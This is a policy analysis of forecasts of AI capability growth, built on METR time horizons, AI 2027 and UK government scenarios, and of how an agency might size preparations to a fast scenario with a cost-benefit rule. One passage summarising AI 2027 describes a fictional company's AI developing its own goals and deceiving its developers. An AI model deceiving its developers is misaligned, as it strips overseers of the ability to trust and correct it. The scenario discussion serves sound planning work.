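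A forecaster who extended the old line in April 2024 would have predicted a gain of about 13 points by November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. At the new rate, the gain was about 25 points. Even the top of Epoch's 90% interval for the old rate, 11 points a year, gives only 18 points over that period. Epoch calculated the interval in hindsight, and a forecaster in 2024 would have had a wider one, but nothing in the earlier data pointed to a rate of 15.5 points a year.

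The forecaster would also have been slow to notice the gap. The two rates differ by about 7 points a year, and the interval for a single model usually extends 2 to 4 points either side of its score, and further for older models. It would have taken around six months for the gap to stand out from the measurement error, and longer to rule out a single unusually good model as the explanation.

### Why growth might slow down or speed up

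The main argument for a slowdown is that companies can't keep increasing their computing power so fast. Suppose they now quadruple it every year and the time horizon doubles every four months. If the horizon depends only on computing power, and companies start doubling their computing power each year instead, the horizon will double every eight months. Growing from 12 hours to 160 hours would then take 30 months instead of 15.

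Some of the recent acceleration may also be temporary. Epoch notes that the acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold while that spending is a small part of the training budget, but once it makes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

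The argument for a speed-up is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

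METR estimates an overall speed-up of about a factor of two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several caveats to this estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can do little to check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

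The result also depends on unreleased models. Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A planner who fits a trend to public models may notice an acceleration months late.

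Other evidence suggests that the benchmarks make progress look faster than it is in practice. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. This covers only a few months at one company, but METR's November update also suggests that the benchmarks overstate progress on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

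These findings can all be true, because they concern different kinds of work. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, and METR's older tasks and the Anthropic index consist largely of work of that kind. An agency worried about AI breaking into computer networks should probably give the benchmark trends a lot of weight, since it is usually clear whether a break-in has succeeded. If the agency is worried about AI running a research programme, a forecast based on the same trends may put the danger too early.

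The shape of the curve is also uncertain. METR's January note says there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, because a system that could do everything people can would have no limit on its time horizon. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings, from 12 hours to about six years of full-time work, would take 26 months. They would take 40 months at a constant rate, and 64 if each doubling took 10% longer than the one before. But the first two doublings would take 7.6, 8 or 8.4 months in these three cases, and those differences are far too small to measure.

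The AI Futures Project's forecasting model includes a similar parameter for how much harder each doubling is than the last. According to METR's note, changing this one number can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. An automated coder is a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

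### How well past forecasts have done

METR's original trend was too slow almost immediately. In the nine months after METR published it, time horizons grew about sixfold, while the trend's seven-month doubling time would have given 2.4-fold growth.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a larger miss. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that the length of task models can do without writing out their reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, about five months after their data ended, they estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could already do tasks of between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes.

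Forecasters who are free to depart from the trend have also underestimated test scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best results on four benchmarks for June 2022. On MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, they predicted 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated the result on a third benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

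The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with a panel of experts and a panel of superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. It later checked the forecasts that had come due by mid-2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' skill at forecasting events such as elections or wars evidently did not carry over to AI.

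Estimates of when AI will match people at most work are harder to judge because none of the predicted dates has arrived, but their instability suggests they are unreliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. When asked instead about the full automation of labour, the researchers gave a median date of 2116. Rewording the same question can shift the answer by another ten to fifteen years.

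Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates of the time until general AI have shortened from fifty years to five. The forecast date has also moved later at times. The site's median for the first general AI system was around 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026. Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, although his own group judged that events had been slower than in *AI 2027*, the fast scenario it published in 2025.

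Most of the misses on benchmarks were underestimates of progress, but they are not enough reason for planners to expect everything sooner than forecasters say. The misses are not independent. Steinhardt's contest and the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise both included MATH and MMLU, so the same few advances in language models surprised both groups. Progress on OpenAI's real research tasks was slower, which is a reason not to move forecasts of practical work earlier as well. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts for anyone to know how well calibrated its methods are.

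### What a planner can take from a trend

A trend gives a planner a central forecast. If the agency uses METR's figure for models since 2023, that forecast is a horizon of about 69 hours at the end of 2026 and month-long tasks in June 2027. The forecast is explicit enough for others to check, and the agency can recalculate it whenever METR publishes new results. The agency should record which models, tasks and starting value it used, because a different choice can move the forecast date by months even if AI itself hasn't changed.

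At the fastest rate in the data, AI would be able to do month-long tasks in January 2027. That is a useful minimum for the pace of progress in the plan's worst-case scenario, because AI has already progressed that fast for two years and an agency can hardly call another year of it implausible.

But the upper band is not a worst case, because it leaves out any acceleration beyond what has already happened. Suppose the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic had applied to time horizons throughout the industry from February 2026, halving the doubling time from 131 days to 65. The horizon at the end of the year would then be about 390 hours, two and a half times the highest figure in the table for any starting year. This is not a forecast, because it isn't clear that gains on Anthropic's index translate into time horizons in this way. But METR's evidence makes a speed-up of that size at least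 plausible.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not to optimise a plan around a single date. For the worst case, the agency has to ask what could make progress faster than it has ever been and how likely that is. The answer probably depends most on how much of AI research could be automated. Estimating that requires evidence about how AI companies work as well as a trend line through past scores.

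## Building an upper planning scenario for AI capability growth

A worst-case scenario should have AI progressing at least as fast as it has in the recent past. To use that minimum in planning, the agency has to decide what to measure and over what period. It then needs a reason why progress might speed up, the dates that would follow, and a check that those dates are physically possible. Published scenarios can save it some of this work, but most were not meant to set an upper bound.

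### The measure and the period

The agency is preparing for AI that can complete a month-long project without help, so the natural measure is METR's time horizon rather than the Epoch index. The agency should specify the success rate it requires and the kind of task, because changing either can move the projected dates by a year or more.

The scenario has to last at least as long as the slowest preparation, which takes two years. A one-year scenario wouldn't show what the agency could face in the second year, while it was still preparing. A much longer scenario would be mostly guesswork, because errors in the growth rate compound. If the true doubling time is 10% longer than the agency assumed, the horizon will be 22% lower than expected by the time the agency predicted four doublings, and less than half the expected figure by the time it predicted twelve. January 2027 to December 2028 is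 a reasonable period, provided the agency extends it at each review.

### The mechanism and the dates it implies

An agency that assumes faster progress than ever before has to explain what would cause it. Otherwise it could pick any speed, and nobody would have a basis for disputing the choice. Most fast scenarios rely on AI systems helping to build their successors.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* measures this with a "progress multiplier". If the multiplier is 1.5, a company with AI assistance makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, according to the authors, and the rest comes from more computing power, which grows at its normal rate in the scenario. With a multiplier of m, overall progress therefore speeds up by a factor of

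s = (m + 1) / 2

A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which is rounded to 5. The formula can also be used to find the multiplier needed for a given speed-up. METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, which would need a multiplier of 3. A threefold speed-up, the top of METR's plausible range, would need 5.

Suppose the agency assumes that progress throughout the industry is twice as fast during 2027. It starts from the fastest trend in METR's data, which has a doubling time of 89 days and reaches a horizon of 157 hours at the end of 2026. The speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 45 days. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, or 167 in a month, the agency gets these dates:

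| Milestone | Date in the agency's scenario |
|---|---|
| Month-long test tasks, 50% success | January 2027 |
| Month-long test tasks, 80% success | April 2027 |
| Year-long test tasks, 50% success | June 2027 |
| Month-long real projects | August 2027 |

The August date requires an estimate of how much harder real projects are than test tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, imagined a system that completes month-long software tasks 80% of the time when it has clear instructions, automatic tests of its work and a fairly small body of code. They estimated how much more progress it would need to handle large bodies of code, vague instructions without tests, several connected projects, and the specialised work of an AI company. The median estimates for these steps add up to about 8 months of progress at the 2024 pace for Jurkovic, 12 for Lifland, and 34 for two professional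 forecasters at the firm FutureSearch, though adding medians is only a rough guide to the total. The agency uses the shortest estimate because it wants a fast scenario, and the speed-up halves it to four months.

If the agency starts its two-year programme in January 2027, it will finish about seventeen months after AI can do such projects. It therefore needs something working by August 2027, even if that is only the emergency team on loan from other departments.

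The scenario may count some of the speed-up twice, since AI was already helping researchers during the period that produced the 89-day trend. Double counting would make the scenario more severe, which is tolerable in a worst case, but the agency should record the possibility so that a later reviewer can correct for it.

By the end of 2027, the same doubling time gives a horizon of about 46,000 hours, or 23 years of one person's work. Nobody can time a human on a task that long. For horizons beyond about a year of work, the agency should describe what AI systems are doing, such as running a research programme without supervision, instead of quoting hours.

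### Limits on computing power, electricity and data

The tightest limit is probably experiment time. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power and can't be rushed just because the researchers think faster. Suppose a share f of research time goes on waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else k times faster. Then the multiplier is

m = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

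If waiting for experiments takes up 22% of research time and AI speeds up the rest thirtyfold, the multiplier is only 4. *AI 2027* gives the same multiplier for a company with AI coders equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. Even infinitely fast coders would raise it only to 4.5. The agency's scenario needs a multiplier of 3, so it is possible only if waiting for experiments takes up less than a third of research time.

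This formula keeps the number of experiments fixed, but AI could choose better experiments and learn more from each one. *AI 2027* needs something like this to reach a multiplier of 50 by September 2027, because with the same experiments, waiting would have to take up less than 2% of research time. A multiplier of 3 is therefore much easier to defend in a planning scenario. It needs mainly fast and competent coding, while a multiplier of 50 depends on AI having much better scientific judgement than people.

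Companies can also run more experiments by buying more chips. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that the performance of the leading computing clusters has doubled every 10 months since 2020. At that rate, the leading clusters would have 2.3 times as much computing power after a year. Most of the data centres that companies will use in 2027 are probably already under construction, so the agency can check this part of its scenario against those projects.

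Electricity matters more in the second year. In *AI 2027*, AI uses 33 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026, about 2.5% of the country's generating capacity. If that doubled every year, the share would reach 10% by the end of 2028. Companies would struggle to connect that much power in time, so an agency that assumes rapid growth in computing capacity throughout 2028 should explain where the electricity would come from.

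Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the Government Office for Science. A conflict there could cut off the supply and slow AI progress for years. The agency can leave this out of its fast scenario because a disruption would give it more time to prepare.

Data shortages are more likely to slow AI progress on some kinds of work than on all of them. Public text written by people may run out before 2030, but developers can also train models on artificial data and on tasks that a program can check. They have fewer options for specialised work where good examples are scarce, so the agency could set later dates for work such as running a hospital.

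### What lies above the bound

Some forecasters think progress could be much faster. *AI 2027* describes AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything over the course of 2027. It treats a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible, and at the fastest pace this stage would take about ten weeks.

The agency needs a rule for leaving such cases out. Suppose it excludes anything its expert panel gives less than a 5% chance. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published three sets of forecasts for a *superhuman coder*, a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The 80% intervals began in 2026, 2026 and 2027, so each forecast gave roughly a one-in-ten chance of a superhuman coder by the year its interval began. An agency that trusted these forecasters could not have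 excluded one arriving in 2027 under the 5% rule. A one-in-ten chance would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood on the UK risk register's scale, the same as a pandemic.

Those forecasts assumed that no government or company would deliberately slow AI down, and they are now out of date. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The agency can't use the old figures to decide whether the scenario should include a superhuman coder in 2027, so it has to ask a panel now, and the panel's answer could support either choice.

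The agency can also have a practical reason to exclude a case. If AI surpassed people at everything within ten weeks, the agency would have no time to build anything and would have to rely on what it already had, so a ten-week timetable would add little to its programme. The case might still change the agency's priorities, for example by making it more urgent to get legal powers to halt a dangerous training run, so the agency should consider it before leaving it out.

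Other cases involve a different kind of event, such as the theft of a model. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading company's best model in February 2027. The theft changes who controls the most capable AI but not what it can do that month, and an agency that had planned to work with one or two American companies would need a different response. This calls for a second scenario with the same speed of AI progress. For every case it leaves out, the agency should record the reason, who made the judgement and what probability they gave the case.

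### *AI 2027* as a candidate

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI to speed up its own research. These are the main steps, with multipliers from the scenario and from a summary by the AI Futures Project:

| Date in *AI 2027* | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help its researchers with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Almost match top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
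| March 2027 | Outperform the best human coders | 4 |
| August 2027 | Outperform the best human AI researchers | 25 |
| November 2027 | Vastly outperform them | 250 |
| December 2027 | Greatly outperform the best humans at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

By September OpenBrain's AI has developed goals of its own and is willing to deceive the company to pursue them. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing China and one in which it slows down.

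AI 2027 presents its scenario as a forecast, stating that "our goal is predictive accuracy". Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches people at most work, though their median dates were later. These views are compatible because someone could give 2027 a 20% chance and spread the other 80% thinly over the following decades, which would make 2027 the most likely year even though the AI would probably arrive later.

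The date of the superhuman coder depends heavily on assumptions that METR's data can't settle. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a system that could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success in March 2025, and assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months. They disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was six weeks of work and Lifland's was ten years, partly because he thought test tasks were much easier than real ones. They also gave a 40–45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Without any further speed-up from AI research, these assumptions give the following dates:

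| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Ten years of work | April 2031 | April 2028 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take only 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. A planner who assumes this has in effect chosen an end date, and the required horizon makes little difference. This is why the dates in the right-hand column are much closer together.

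None of the four dates is as early as March 2027, so the scenario also needs a substantial speed-up from AI research. This speed-up was the weakest part of the forecast. In December 2025 the forecasters reported that a mistake in their code had exaggerated the early speed-ups and moved their model's median date by about nine months.

*AI 2027* is still a useful candidate for an upper scenario because it has monthly dates and a mechanism that others can examine. An agency should use those and leave out most of the plot. The plot includes details about Chinese espionage, American politics and company security that are very unlikely to all happen as described. Officials who find the espionage implausible may also reject the dates, even though the dates don't depend on it.

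### *AI Scenarios 2030* as a candidate

The Government Office for Science built its June 2026 scenarios from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it replaces, and how far countries cooperate. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty. The five scenarios share three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off:

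| Scenario | Capability score | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | The same, but many companies and countries have leading systems |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | Match an average person at most cognitive tasks by 2030 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | The same from 2029, with far more job losses |
| Take-Off | 5 | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 |

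The team designed the method to produce variety. For the original set, it defined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new edition keeps this approach and adds a sixth uncertainty.

Two scenarios with the same AI but different consequences are especially useful. Unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth but rises to recession levels in Transformation Economy, because companies there use AI mainly to replace staff. A department that varied only the speed of AI progress would miss that difference.

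The Government Office for Science describes the scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty and gives no probabilities. But it defines the ends of each scale as the limits of what is plausible in 2030, so Take-Off comes close to an upper bound on how capable AI could be by then. Take-Off is a weak bound on timing, though. In that scenario AI overtakes experts from 2029, while in *AI 2027* it surpasses everyone in December 2027. An agency that needs two years to prepare and starts in January 2027 would be ready just in time for Take-Off but more than a year late for *AI 2027*.

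The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the set of scenarios. It assumed high AI capability, reasoning that the important question for the health service is how the UK deploys and governs advanced AI. It chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future, and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, AI experts and others.

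Taking capability as given was a sensible way to find weaknesses in the health service, and it avoided a long argument about forecasts. But it doesn't test what happens if the capability arrives early. A hospital with a good plan for AI diagnosis in 2030 may have no way to introduce it safely in 2028. The department would need to add dates to these scenarios before using them as an upper bound.

### The OECD and the International AI Safety Report

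The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, considers four scenarios in its 2026 report *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all of their abilities by 2030. The OECD treats all four as plausible and does not say which is most likely.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a similar range of scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

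Both documents explore possibilities without setting a bound. Their main value to the agency is political, because an official who proposes a scenario of accelerating progress can show a sceptical finance ministry that two international bodies consider acceleration plausible. But both concentrate on where AI might stand in 2030, so the agency would have to work out for itself how AI would get there.

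### When would AI complete month-long tasks?

In the UK's middle trajectory, AI progress continues at roughly its current rate and AI systems complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. AI systems can do this from 2029 in Transformation Economy and by 2030 in Augmented Growth. Readers can use METR's data to check whether these dates fit the trend.

The Government Office for Science puts the time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026 and says that it doubles about every 7 months. To reach 167 hours, it has to double log₂(167/12) = 3.8 times. That takes 26.6 months, until April 2028. With a doubling time of 4 months, closer to most recent estimates, it takes 15.2 months, until May 2027. (A 160-hour month would bring these dates forward by less than two weeks.)

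The same document implies a third rate. It reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every 3.1 months. At that rate, AI reaches month-long tasks in January 2027. "Current trends continue" could therefore mean any of three dates spread over fifteen months, even if we use only METR's results and figures from one document or other recent estimates.

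All three dates are earlier than 2029. Read literally, Transformation Economy implies a doubling time of about 9 months, which is slower than any of METR's estimates, even though it is supposed to describe a continuation. The slow trajectory looks even stranger. By 2030, it has AI completing software tasks that take an expert days, but with a 7-month doubling time the horizon would reach a 40-hour week in February 2027.

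The most likely explanation is that the Government Office for Science means something more demanding than METR does. METR's figure is for 50% success, while the UK scenario describes AI that makes so few errors that people trust it. Using the average steepness of METR's curves, 80% success requires another 2.3 doublings:

| Success rate | Doubling every 3.1 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
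|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% | August 2027 | February 2028 | August 2029 |

At 80% success and a doubling time of 7 months, the result agrees with the UK scenario, though that doesn't show that the scenario was calculated this way. An 80% success rate may still be too low for work that people trust without checking. A 99% rate would take more than five further doublings, but METR's curve is only a rough guide that far from the 50% point.

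The kind of work also matters. METR's results come mostly from software tasks that a program can check, while the UK scenario covers most work that a person could do remotely. Lifland and Jurkovic collected estimates for moving from tidy software tasks to real software projects. These add 8 to 34 months at the 2024 pace, which moves the date from February 2028 to between October 2028 and December 2030. Nobody has comparable estimates for accountancy or policy advice, where there is less data and good work is harder to recognise.

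The Government Office for Science acknowledges that METR's data doesn't directly measure messier work, and says its higher-capability scenarios are not a simple extrapolation from any one benchmark. A date of 2029 may well be reasonable for the work it has in mind. But two departments could both adopt the middle trajectory without noticing that one expects month-long tasks in 2027 and the other in 2030. An agency that uses this trajectory should restate it as, for example, "80% success on month-long software tasks by August 2029", and give a separate date for the work it cares about.

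## Whether plans should be sized to the fast scenario

In the agency's fast scenario, AI can do month-long real projects by August 2027. The agency has to decide how much to spend on being ready by then. It could prepare fully for that date, prepare for its central forecast and risk being late, or plan some measures around the fast scenario and others around the central forecast.

### The argument from unequal costs

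The usual argument for preparing is that a government loses far more by being unprepared for a crisis than by preparing for one that never happens, since in the second case it loses only what it spent. Preparation takes years, and a government that finishes after the crisis may gain nothing from it.

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) supports this argument with examples from American foreign policy. The attacks of September 11 overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce the country's commitments abroad, revolutions in the Arab world drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those trends might take. These examples show the harm surprises do, but they include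 only crises that happened. To judge whether preparing is worthwhile, a planner would also need to know how often governments prepared for crises that never came.

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. If it starts only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

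Sarma and colleagues give both the argument about costs and the case against it. (They disclose that language models did the primary drafting of their report, while researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The argument is that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, the government will have paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring that it can use anyway. They accept this argument for security, where they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, but they don't think it settles every question about AI policy.

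However, a fast scenario can weaken the case for slow preparations. The agency's two-year programme would finish seventeen months too late for its upper scenario, and extra spending won't help unless it speeds the programme up. The fast scenario is mainly a reason to do the quick preparations first, such as arranging the emergency team.

### A simple decision rule

A planner can write the argument as a rule. Prepare if

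p · e · L > C

where p is the probability of the fast scenario, L is the loss it would cause if nobody prepared, e is the share of that loss that preparation would avoid, and C is the cost of preparing. The left-hand side is the loss that the agency can expect to avoid.

Suppose the programme costs £10 million (C), the loss would be £2 billion (L), and preparation would avoid half of it (e = 0.5). The agency should prepare if p is greater than £10 million / (0.5 × £2 billion), or 1%. It therefore has good reason to prepare even if it thinks the fast scenario has only a 2% chance of happening.

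The answer depends on the details of the programme:

| Change to the example | Prepare if | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100p > 1 | 1% |
| The programme finishes late and avoids only 5% of the loss | 10p > 1 | 10% |
| It also does harm worth 4 units, whatever happens | 100p > 1 + 4 | 5% |
| It makes the fast scenario 5 percentage points likelier | 100p > 1 + 5 | 6% |
| The agency could wait for a reliable warning and still avoid 30% of the loss | 100p − 1 > 59p | 2.4% |

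The third row could describe a licensing rule that protects large companies from smaller competitors. Harm of 99 units or more would rule the programme out even if the fast scenario were certain.

In the fourth row, the preparation itself speeds up AI. Without it, the expected loss is pL. With it, the agency pays C and the expected loss is (p + d)(1 − e)L, where d is the increase in probability. Preparing is better if

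p · e · L > C + d(1 − e)L

A government might cause such an increase if it responds to the fast scenario by racing to build the most powerful AI first. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) compares such a race to the nuclear arms race, which brought the United States closer to destruction than it had ever been. Some preparations could also make the loss larger. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises a proposed doctrine in which countries threaten to attack each other's AI projects, because a government would have to start a war based on unreliable intelligence about its rival's progress, with no obvious threshold for attacking. If a measure increases the loss, e is negative and the measure is not justified at any probability.

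The last row compares preparing now with preparing later. If the agency waits, it avoids less of the loss but pays only if the warning comes, so its expected gain is p × (60 − 1). This assumes that the warning always comes in the fast scenario and never otherwise. If the warning would come too late to help, the threshold goes back to 1%.

### Where the probability comes from

The rule needs a probability, and planners adopted the envelope partly to avoid giving one. But the agency already used a probability when it set the upper edge, because it excluded any scenario that its panel gave less than a 5% chance. The remaining scenarios therefore have at least a 5% chance, which is enough to justify the programme in the original example but not the programme that finishes late.

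Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Catastrophic AI risks have no past record like the accidents an insurer uses to estimate the risk of a car crash, and no precise model like the rules a poker player uses to calculate odds. Estimates of these risks are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are uncertain too, and it may even increase the risk it is supposed to reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can quantify the harm of restricting people's freedom for reasons many of those people reject.

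These are good reasons not to trust a precise value of p, but the rule only requires judging whether p is above the threshold. Suppose experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 30%. All of those estimates would justify a measure with a threshold of 0.05%, and none would justify one with a threshold of 50%. If the threshold is 1%, the answer depends on which expert the agency believes, and the rule can't settle that.

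### Opportunity costs and unlimited spending

An agency that spends money and staff time on the fast scenario can't use them for anything else. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed regulation can favour established companies, obstruct open-source developers and hold back defensive uses of AI. Officials easily overlook these drawbacks because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

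The agency can account for this by setting C at the value of the best alternative use of the money. If £10 million would do £30 million worth of good in hospital cybersecurity, C is 3 and the threshold rises from 1% to 3%. Plans can also harm companies and researchers, but that harm comes mostly from restrictions, and hiring people who can test AI systems doesn't prevent anyone from building them.

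A more serious problem is that a large enough loss seems to justify any amount of spending. Winter and Bullock come close to accepting this. They think a government would be justified in spending almost any amount of money, staff time or political influence to keep its options open. They say that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be justified a thousand times over. For that to be true, the benefit in the other 5% of cases has to be 20,000 times the cost. A £10 million measure would need a benefit of £200 billion, which is conceivable, but a £10 billion measure would need a benefit of £200 trillion, about twice the world's annual economic output.

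The usual reply is to apply the rule to each additional amount of spending. Suppose p is 5% and L is still 200, so the expected loss is 10. If the first £10 million avoids half of the loss, it is worth 5 times its cost. If the second avoids another 20%, it is worth twice its cost. If the third avoids another 5%, it is worth only half its cost, so the agency should stop after the second.

This works only if the loss is finite. If human extinction is an infinite loss, as some people hold, the agency should never stop spending. But the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending on every other possible cause of extinction, and the whole budget can't go to each of them. Winter and Bullock's case for unlimited spending has much the same weakness as the infinite-loss argument for restricting AI, which they resist on the grounds that the potential benefits may be infinite too.

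### Scenarios read as predictions, and slower harms

People may treat a government's worst case as its forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can influence what they predict, because an optimistic one attracts money and talent. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a target that chip companies felt they had to meet. An official scenario in which AI does month-long projects in August 2027 could likewise convince companies that their rivals will have such AI by then. If the date passes uneventfully, the agency may find it harder to get money for the next plan.

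The agency can reduce this risk by publishing its central forecast next to the scenario. For month-long test tasks, it would give January 2027 as the upper case and June 2027 as the central forecast. Some newspapers will still print only the January date, but keeping the scenario secret would prevent outsiders from finding its mistakes, as happened with much of the UK's risk planning.

Planning for the fast case can also draw attention away from harms that take years. A plan built around August 2027 will probably concentrate on cyber attacks and dangerous models, and include little about the gradual loss of jobs or the decline of newspapers. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can base help for workers on observed effects, such as falling wages. But improving unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation, so governments have to start before the effects appear.

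Sarma and colleagues also say that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones. This is true of some tools, such as a team that can test AI systems. But planning for a severe scenario doesn't prepare a government for every milder one, as Britain found when it had stockpiled influenza antivirals and faced a coronavirus instead. The agency should therefore test its plan against a slow scenario with heavy job losses as well as the fast one.

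### Resilience instead of restrictions

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor favor improving *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To delay misuse by more than those few months, a government would have to control which models people can download, and perhaps what researchers can publish.

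A resilient society puts its defences where the harm would occur. If suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and the government tracks dangerous materials, a biological attack becomes harder whether or not the attacker uses AI. In cybersecurity, automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws. The tools were freely available, and defenders adopted them as standard. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this took time. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

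The fast scenario is a problem for this approach because resilience is slow to build. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals have to update their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which is one reason it is tempted by restrictions. If hospitals need two years and attackers get the tools in eight months, resilience alone won't protect the hospitals in time. A delay of a few months could then be valuable, if hospitals use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early testing of new models could give defenders more time, though they don't think restrictions can do much more than that.

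The two sides disagree less about what to do first than their argument suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups and say that three of them will help whatever happens to AI. These include technical expertise in government, early warning systems and defences against known risks. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their first essay, rejects their view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because defences have to keep up with attackers who use AI.

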